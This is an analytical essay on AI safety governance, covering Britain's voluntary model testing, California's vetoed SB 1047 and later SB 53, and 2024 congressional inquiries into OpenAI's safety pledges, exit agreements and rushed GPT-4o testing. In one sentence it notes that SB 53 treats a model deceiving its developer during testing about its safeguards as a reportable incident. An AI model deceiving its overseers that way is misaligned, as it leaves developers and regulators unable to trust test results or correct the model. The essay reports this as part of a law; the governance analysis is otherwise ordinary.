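Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI tests models before and after release in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, and by then it had tested more than 30 (Parallel Parliament). That total does not separate models tested before release from those tested afterwards. AISI publishes results where it can, but ministers will probably not name a company that refuses access. Narayan declined to give the kind of information that the Commons committee had requested in 2024.

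No British law requires a developer to let AISI test a model before release. In July 2025, when a member of Parliament asked about making such tests mandatory, the junior minister Feryal Clark answered that the government would introduce AI legislation (Parallel Parliament). The same week, she said that ministers expected the Seoul signatories to keep their agreements, and that AISI was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers (Parallel Parliament). She did not say what would happen to a company that broke its agreement.

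In September 2026, Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face breach, or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. If Parliament passes the clause that ministers reportedly proposed the following month, developers may no longer be free to refuse.

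## California's SB 1047 and the argument from voluntary commitments

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the largest AI developers write safety plans, follow them and answer to the state's attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. During the debate, OpenAI and a coalition of business groups opposed the bill and pointed to the White House commitments of July 2023 as a sign that the federal government was already dealing with the problem. The signatories had presented those commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived.

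### What the final bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would also have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A state agency could have changed the computing thresholds starting in 2027.

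The bill dealt only with "critical harm", such as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes committed by a model with little human supervision, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it from theft and misuse and to be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control. The developer would also have needed a written safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down. It would have had to publish a redacted version of the protocol, and the attorney general could have requested the full text.

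The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and could not have released it if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

The attorney general would have enforced these duties. A violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also have sued for damages or asked a court to order a company to stop. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with its rivals'.

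SB 1047 would have let employees, contractors and unpaid advisers take evidence of violations to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and barred the company from stopping them or retaliating. It would also have protected those who warned about dangerous models below the bill's size threshold.

Companies had already promised much of this at the White House in 2023 or at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

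| Duty in SB 1047 | Nearest existing pledge | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety protocol | Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | A legal duty to follow it |
| Test before release | Internal and external testing (White House) | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests |
| Do not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Do not deploy a model whose risks the company cannot sufficiently reduce (Seoul) | A court could overrule the company's judgment |
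| Protect the model from theft | Invest in security for model weights (White House) | A standard of reasonable protection, starting before training |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Share information on risks (White House) | A deadline and a named recipient |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Explain what part outsiders play in risk assessment (Seoul) | A compulsory audit of compliance |
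| Be able to shut the model down | No direct equivalent | The whole duty |
| Protect whistleblowers | No direct equivalent | The whole duty |

According to a summary of *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), Wiener said he was asking the laboratories to formalize safety evaluations they had already publicly promised. That is a fair description of the bill's testing and planning requirements, but not of its provisions on audits, shutdown or whistleblowers. The bill was milder in one respect than what Altman had requested from the Senate in 2023, because it would not have required developers to get a license.

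### OpenAI's letter

In a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024, copied to Newsom, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the bill's aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the gravest risks concern national security (OpenAI, 2024). He warned that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand these risks. This concern is reasonable, since judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes rare expertise and perhaps classified information. The bill partly addressed it by requiring developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute.

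Kwon's other main argument was that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener responded to such warnings by saying that moving would not help a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state.

Kwon first cited the voluntary commitments to show that the Biden administration was already acting, listing them with the October 2023 executive order and several international declarations, including those from Bletchley and Seoul. Of these, only the executive order imposed legal duties on AI developers.

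The second passage is inaccurate. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, which he said "included a series of voluntary commitments". Companies do not sign executive orders, and the commitments were a separate document the White House published three months earlier. The order's main provision for developers required them to report their training plans and test results. The error was probably careless drafting, since Kwon had described the sequence correctly earlier in the letter. But an official who read only the second passage could easily have thought that the pledges carried the authority of a presidential order.

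Kwon added that the commitments had "reinforced our existing practices". If so, a law requiring the same practices should have cost OpenAI little. Liability and officials' discretion could still have made the bill expensive, but Kwon did not argue this. Wiener replied that Kwon's letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He was nearly right, because although Kwon objected to putting state officials in charge of enforcement, he did not say that any safety duty was unworkable or excessive.

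Kwon also wrote that members of Congress had introduced "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models", and he named three that OpenAI supported. He said the Future of AI Innovation Act would give congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research resources, and the NSF AI Education Act would train workers. He did not say that any of them would require developers to test models or write safety plans. He did not mention the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing framework, the federal proposal that most resembled what Altman had asked for.

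Congress did not pass any of the three bills before its term ended in January 2025, so they lapsed. Trump revoked the executive order that same month. Kwon could not have known who would win the election, but it was only eleven weeks away when he wrote, and any new president can revoke an executive order on the first day. Of the federal measures he had cited, mainly the pledges remained.

### Anthropic's letters

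Anthropic had made the same White House pledge, but it saw the companies' existing safety work as a reason to legislate. On July 23, 2024, its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. He wrote that Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made all the changes the company wanted (Anthropic, 2024). Dempsey noted that the protocols in the bill resembled the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic had used its own framework for two product launches and found the burden reasonable. He also wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

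Dempsey objected to the state judging safety plans before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing their framework, and their first attempt to apply it had still exposed many ambiguities. He feared that officials with no experience of building frontier models would write bad practices into law. He proposed requiring companies to publish a plan and be honest about it, but letting them decide its contents. If a catastrophe followed, a court could count a poor plan against the company.

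Anthropic's proposal would have left companies with a lot of freedom, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in a law modeled on what it already did. But a company could still have faced a lawsuit for misrepresenting its safety work, or for a weak safety plan that contributed to a disaster.

Wiener said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Legislators removed a proposed state division for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred. They kept the requirement that cloud companies check their customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

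On August 21, the day of Kwon's letter, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that Anthropic now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). He was not certain of this and did not ask the governor to sign the bill. He still worried about the audit rules and possible overreach by the attorney general.

Amodei agreed with Kwon that national security might in theory be a matter for Washington, but he doubted Congress would act in time. He expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years. He also conceded that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence" to the companies' safety plans, and that nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its tests. The head of one signatory was therefore telling the governor that officials could not check the safety practices another signatory offered as reassurance.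 His admission is more credible because Anthropic would have been subject to the law.

### The business coalition's request for a veto

On September 6, after the bill had passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and thirteen other groups, including TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association, asked Newsom to veto it. They argued that business wanted safe AI, citing many of their members' support for the White House commitments, the president's executive order and Newsom's own AI order. The coalition said it would support "something similar" in California the following year, by executive order or by statute.

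Most of the coalition's letter was about the bill's cost and reach. The groups complained that the bill required "guarantees" from developers, though the final text required reasonable care. They also said it would make a developer liable for whatever a third party did with its model. The final text covered only harms that the developer's own work had caused or materially enabled, and it classified a company that spent heavily on fine-tuning as a developer in its own right. Even so, the worry about open models had some basis, because someone who publishes a model's weights cannot easily predict what a small modification will do.

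The coalition argued that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent" and urged Newsom not to let the coming election rush him. It wrote that California could act the next year and should first study what the Biden administration had done. The advice to wait would have been better if the federal work had been certain to continue.

In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated August 22, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued against the bill without citing the voluntary commitments. It called the bill premature, warned of a patchwork of state rules, and said the bill would duplicate federal efforts. Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta told him the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, according to ThePrint.

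### The members of Congress

California Democrats in Congress made it politically easier for Newsom to veto the bill, and none of their recorded arguments depends on trusting the companies. Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She argued that the bill would make companies follow standards that did not yet exist, and that it prioritized hypothetical catastrophes over present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also feared that companies would stop publishing their models or leave the state.

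Eight House Democrats, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, raised similar points with Newsom on August 15. They said the bill posed "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that the August amendments had improved the bill but that he should still not let it pass. They argued that the federal government should control the physical materials needed to build weapons of mass destruction, and that the state should defer to Congress on a matter of such national importance, although they had often defended California laws against federal override.

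Eshoo had called Altman "so forthcoming" after dining with him in 2023. When she and Lofgren opposed the bill a year later, they did not cite any company's safety promises, and they apparently trusted OpenAI less than before. They backed the bill's whistleblower protections "especially given recent reporting", citing in a footnote a Washington Post story in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of illegally barring staff from airing safety risks. They also welcomed public reporting by developers and warned that large companies might capture the regulatory process.

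Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). She said she was concerned about California's leadership in AI. Politico had reported a different explanation for her opposition, that Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi rejected that explanation in an interview with KQED and said the bill had "nothing to do with elections".

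The lobbyists often cited these politicians. Kwon quoted Lofgren and cited Pelosi, the California coalition ended its letter with Pelosi's phrase, and the U.S. Chamber cited Lofgren and Khanna. A company has an obvious stake in avoiding a law, so its objections are more persuasive when they come from a legislator with years of work on AI policy.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or any company's own safety framework, and he did not claim that developers were already managing the risks.

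Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

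Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so Newsom's objection to the size threshold has some force. But a bill that covers the largest models and misses some small ones still covers more than no bill. The voluntary pledges left in place by the veto also focused on the most powerful models, and they could create the same false sense of security with no one to enforce them. Newsom's point about how models are used is weaker for critical harms, because a developer releasing a general-purpose model cannot know which customer will try to use it to make a weapon.

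The opponents' arguments compare with Newsom's as follows.

| | Company pledges | Weak evidence or immature science | Open models | Economy and innovation | Federal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Briefly | Yes | Yes |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | No | Called the bill premature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
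| Newsom | No | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected |

Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach might "well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that the consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". These statements suggest that he did not think voluntary pledges were enough.

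Other parts of the letters may have influenced Newsom. The California coalition had complained that the bill equated size with risk and so missed cheaper dangerous models, which is close to his main objection. Lofgren had told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same eight words appear in the veto message. This is probably not a coincidence, but it may mean only that someone on Newsom's staff had her letter at hand. If Newsom took these arguments from the bill's opponents, he was accepting their criticism of the bill, not a company's assurances about its safeguards.

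Newsom may have relied on voluntary commitments indirectly. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work as an example of science-based risk management. The institute could not compel companies to hand over models, so its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models depended on access that the two companies had agreed to give only a month before the veto. But Newsom did not mention this access, and he also cited work by his own agencies that did not obviously need it.

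On the published evidence, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without relying on the companies' pledges. OpenAI and the coalition cited the pledges to him, but nothing shows that they persuaded him. His veto message may have left out less presentable motives. It began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he may have feared losing them more than he let on. Executives may also have reassured him in private.

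### Wiener's reply

Wiener responded to the argument from voluntary commitments even though Newsom had not made it. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he called the laboratories' commitments "admirable" but said voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He added that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This was slightly overstated, because Biden's reporting requirement was still in force.

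Wiener also mocked Newsom for complaining both that the bill went too far and that it did not go far enough. The two complaints are compatible, since a size threshold can cover harmless uses of a large model and exclude a dangerous small one. Wiener's stronger complaint was that the governor's office had not offered these criticisms while the legislature could still have amended the bill.

Lofgren praised the veto and said Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024). Tony Samp, head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Roll Call that Newsom had signed 17 other AI-related bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and data transparency.

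The strongest argument for preferring pledges to a law like SB 1047 is that companies can revise a pledge as they learn, whereas a legislature may take years to correct a statute. Dempsey's account of Anthropic's first attempt to apply its framework supports this. A company might also promise less if a court could later enforce every word. But these are reasons to draft a flexible law. They do not show that signatories will keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive, and they do not address developers that never signed.

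### The working group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of experts would help California develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. He asked them for the empirical analysis he had found missing from the bill.

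The group published its final report on June 17, 2025, recommending a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing a particular bill. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the experts wrote that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks, and of concerns about loss of control, had grown since their March draft. They drew partly on the companies' voluntary reports of "concerning capability jumps". So less than a year after the veto, Newsom's own experts had supplied some of the evidence he wanted.

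Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their recommendations. His office said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and establish safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. The bill requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, though they may redact commercial secrets. They must also report critical safety incidents to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, the period Anthropic had wanted in SB 1047. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer during testing about how well its safeguards work, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also protects employees who reveal critical risks or violations.

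Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. This makes a company's description of its safety practices enforceable, unlike the White House pledge. But each company still writes its own framework and can weaken it if it publishes the change with a justification.

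SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. It creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, requires no annual audits or shutdown capability, and does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. For a first violation involving a model trained with $100 million of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty ten times as large as SB 53 does, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

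Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI instead asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Signing either was voluntary, as were the commitments Kwon had cited a year earlier as a reason to leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government.

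## The 2024 congressional inquiries into OpenAI

On July 22, 2024, five United States senators wrote to Sam Altman after reports that OpenAI had given a safety team too little computing power, threatened to take equity from departing employees to keep them silent, and rushed the testing of a new model. Jason Kwon had to defend the company's promises to the senators three weeks before he cited its voluntary commitments in his letter against SB 1047. Three other members of Congress wrote to Altman in August, and in September a Senate subcommittee took sworn testimony from a former OpenAI director and a former researcher.

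OpenAI changed its employment agreements and agreed to let a government institute test its models. There is no public sign that the inquiries led to a penalty, a subpoena or a federal statute.

### The promise of 20 percent

On July 5, 2023, seven weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, OpenAI announced a team to work on superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team, which aimed to solve the problem within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute is the processing power for training and running AI models.

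OpenAI made this pledge to the public rather than to officials, but senators later held the company to it. The pledge included a number, unlike the White House commitments made sixteen days later.

The number was less definite than it looked, because further down the announcement OpenAI spread the computing "over the next four years" and said it expected many teams to contribute, although the new team was its main bet. This left it room to give some of the computing to other people working on the same problem. OpenAI also said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work to make products like ChatGPT safer.

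The team lasted ten months. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, never returned to work after Altman got his job back. He and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

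*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) drew on half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and when it asked for extra capacity between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

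Five sources said the team's trouble had worsened after the attempt to remove Altman, while a sixth said it had existed from the start. If the five were right, the cause may have been the absence of Sutskever, who had defended the team in budget disputes. But if the team had been in trouble from the start, OpenAI had hardly tried to keep its promise.

All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But Leike complained under his own name, and William Saunders, a former member of the team, told the Senate under oath that the team's leaders had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

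### Exit agreements and a complaint to the SEC

Some of Kahn's sources were afraid of losing their equity in OpenAI. In May 2024, Vox had reported that the company required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose equity they had already earned. Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

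On June 4, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Saunders signed it and attached the text to his testimony, which the Senate published as *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024). The signatories wrote that companies had "only weak obligations" to tell governments what they knew about the risks of their systems, and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from filling the gap. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

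At least one whistleblower also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Kohn (2024), the whistleblowers' lawyer, alleged in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that the agreements were "clear violations of the Dodd Frank Act", a 2010 law that protects people who report securities violations. On July 1 his firm wrote to the SEC's chairman urging an immediate investigation.

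Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, later quoted that letter. According to Warren and Trahan (2024), the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts required employees to give up government rewards for reporting wrongdoing and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. If these allegations were true, a regulator who wanted to check Altman's assurances with his staff would have needed OpenAI's permission.

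### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on May 13, 2024. The model was the first major test of the company's Preparedness Framework, which was intended to catch catastrophic risks before release. On July 12, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

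OpenAI defended the tests through a representative of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously. He said that a week was enough to complete them but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

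He said the team had rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises executives, that it would have little time. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work.

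Both sides agreed that the tests took a week but disagreed about whether that was enough. The fallback plan is good evidence that the team was prepared for a bad result, but it would have been much less useful against a danger that hurried testers missed. The representative himself recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again," and Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

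OpenAI probably kept its White House pledge on testing, which set no minimum amount. Held said the company had run extensive internal and external tests to comply. But a senator who had heard Altman describe more than six months of work on GPT-4 would probably not have expected OpenAI to test a later model in a week.

In response to the report, White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson said that leading companies had made voluntary commitments on independent testing and transparency, and repeated that President Biden "expects they will meet" them. Her statement included no plan to check whether a week had been enough.

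### The first two letters

The five senators who wrote to Altman on July 22 were Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, Peter Welch of Vermont and Mark Warner of Virginia, and independent Angus King of Maine. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), they described the White House commitments as "an important step towards building this trust" and asked him twelve questions. They also had a practical reason to ask, because OpenAI was working with national security and defense agencies on cybersecurity tools.

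They first asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research. They then asked Altman to confirm that he would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other provision that could punish employees for speaking out. Further questions covered internal complaints, retaliation and protection against theft.

The senators asked whether independent experts could examine OpenAI's models before release and have a role in the company's governance. They also asked OpenAI to commit to giving US government agencies its next major model before deployment. In a footnote to this question, they cited Politico's report that most leading developers had failed to give Britain's AISI early access. They asked what misuse OpenAI had found after releasing its models and whether it would publish assessments of the models'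 impact. In their last question, they requested documents showing how OpenAI "plans to meet" the commitments it had made to the White House a year earlier.

As with the White House pledge on outside testing, OpenAI could answer some of these questions truthfully without revealing much. The request for government access was harder to evade because it called for a new promise with a specific recipient.

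Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned for whistleblowers for years, wrote to OpenAI on August 1, after his staff had requested records from the company on July 19 and July 29. Grassley (2024) asked only for copies of any revised employment agreements, the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023, and details of every request by an employee to disclose information to federal authorities. The last answer would have been hard to interpret, since a small number of requests could mean either that few employees had concerns or that few dared to ask.

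Grassley misread some of his evidence. He wrote that the Washington Post had quoted several employees admitting that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. But the preparedness representative had used the word "skirted" in a denial, saying, "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]." A week later, Warren and Trahan made a smaller mistake when they quoted the June open letter as the source of a statement about losing confidence in OpenAI, which does not appear in it. The lawmakers' questions did not depend on these errors, but a company under investigation can use such mistakes to cast doubt on the rest of a letter.

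### OpenAI's reply and the two meanings of 20 percent

Kwon answered the five senators on July 31. He said OpenAI was upholding the 20% commitment. But he described it as a promise to allocate, over several years, at least 20% of the computing resources the company "had secured" by July 2023. He added that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team.

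The senators had asked about 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, which most readers would take to mean a fifth of whatever the company had. Kwon answered a narrower question without saying so. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reported that the company would keep its promise to allocate "20% of its computing resources", which suggests that the distinction was easy to miss.

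An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters. Suppose OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of computing a year in July 2023, and its capacity then doubled every year.

| Year | Company's total | 20% of the current total | 20% of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 20% of one year's July 2023 capacity, spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
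| 3 | 400 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 800 | 160 | 20 | 5 |
| Four years | 1,500 | 300 | 80 | 20 |

Under the senators' wording, safety research would get 300 units over four years. Under OpenAI's wording, it would get 80 or 20, depending on how the company did the calculation. If the total were 20, safety research would receive 5 of the company's 800 units in the fourth year, or about 0.6%, and OpenAI could still say it was honoring a 20% commitment. The gap would be wider if the company grew faster.

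One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never told the team which calculation it was using. The source also raised the possibility that the company would provide 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. In that case, nobody could have shown before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. The team's complaints about its first ten months therefore do not prove that OpenAI broke the promise as worded.

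The case against OpenAI is stronger on the purpose of the computing. In its 2023 announcement, the company had reserved the computing for superintelligence alignment, which it distinguished from work on the safety of existing products. Kwon was right that OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute, but his phrase, "AI safety", could cover both kinds of work. The senators had made it easier for him to use this broad term by using it in their question.

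Even if OpenAI could still meet the literal commitment, it had disbanded the main team within a year and repeatedly refused that team's requests, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the announcement. Outsiders could not settle the matter because Kwon's answer gave no figures. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not intend to honor the commitment, so he could avoid giving one by saying that it did.

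Kwon was more forthcoming about the exit agreements. He said OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees and told them so in May and July. According to Bloomberg, the company made an exception for mutual agreements, in which both sides promise not to criticize each other.

The senators had also asked whether OpenAI might stop its critics from selling their equity in tender offers, which are sales that a private company arranges for its employees. Kwon repeated that the company had never canceled vested equity and would not do so, which did not answer the question. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so a former employee shut out of tender offers could keep their equity but have no practical way to sell it.

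Kwon said OpenAI was moving toward an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model for testing, which was the closest thing in the reply to a new safety commitment. Altman repeated the statement on X.

### Warren and Trahan's follow-up

After seeing Kwon's reply, Warren and Trahan wrote on August 8 to ask for details. Kwon had mentioned an anonymous "Integrity Line" for employees, introduced in March 2024. They asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who had used it. They also asked whether the employee handbook, which now allowed reports to government agencies, would override a conflicting employment contract.

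Kwon had written that a Deployment Safety Board would approve the release of models above "a certain capability threshold", and Warren and Trahan asked what the threshold was. They had reason to doubt the board's authority, because Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India before the board approved it. They requested an account of every time a product had bypassed OpenAI's safety protocols, and a chart showing who could veto a release.

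Their most important question was whether the planned agreement with the AI Safety Institute would let the institute "delay or halt" a release. With access alone, the government's scientists could warn OpenAI about a dangerous model, but the company could still release it.

Warren and Trahan also brought up Altman's personal investments. In 2023 he had told Senator Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI, which suggested that he had no financial reason to hurry. But the Wall Street Journal had valued his other investments at at least $2.8 billion, and a growing number of the companies he owned shares in did business with OpenAI. His stake in Reddit rose in value by $69 million when the site announced a partnership with OpenAI. He had also invested in Rain AI, a chip developer, and OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from it.

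None of this contradicts what Altman told Kennedy, but a senator reassured by his answer would have wanted to know about these deals. Warren and Trahan asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy and the results of any audit committee investigation. It is not publicly clear how fully OpenAI answered them or Grassley.

### The insiders' hearing

On September 17, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Saunders, two former employees of other technology companies, and Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023. OpenAI had no witness there, so nobody presented its side. Hendrix (2024) published the transcript in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*.

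Blumenthal opened by recalling Altman's private assurance about safeguards. He said the lesson of social media was "don't trust big tech", and he did not say whether he had believed the assurance or whether it had changed anything he did. His account is good evidence that Altman gave the assurance but no evidence that Blumenthal relied on it.

Hawley said executives had made "a lot of promises" to the subcommittee and always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they were saying. He told the witnesses, "today we start to test those promises". He then read Toner the passage from Altman's 2023 testimony about testing and independent audits, and asked whether it was accurate.

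Toner said this could be an accurate description of the company's activities. For her, the question was "how much is enough", and who decided. Altman's statement would be true whether a safety team helped to plan a product from the beginning or received it a couple of weeks before the launch and had to do what it could.

Her answer explains how an executive can give officials an accurate assurance from which they learn almost nothing about safety, so it is more useful than an accusation of lying would have been. Hawley did not ask her specifically about the independent audits, the part of Altman's statement that his own written testimony did not support.

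Toner had also written that her time on the board taught her how fragile internal guardrails are "when money is on the line". Asked for examples, she cited Microsoft's test in India and the hurried launch of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the day before a Google event. She was not a neutral witness, since she had voted as a director to remove Altman. She had also left the board before GPT-4o and was relying on public reports about it. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right, and somewhat fewer if they were wrong.

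Toner was harsher about the argument, used by both Sunak and Lofgren, that the science of AI is too immature for regulation. She said companies making this argument were in effect admitting that they could not tell when their systems would become dangerous, while market pressure pushed them to move faster. She said they then asked the public to accept a promise that "we're being extra, extra safe".

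Saunders, who had more direct experience of the work, credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor". When Blumenthal asked about incentives, Saunders said the company often chose a release date and told customers about it before deciding how much safety work to do in the time left. He had resigned in February 2024, three months before the GPT-4o launch, so his account did not depend on that episode. He said he left because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions by itself.

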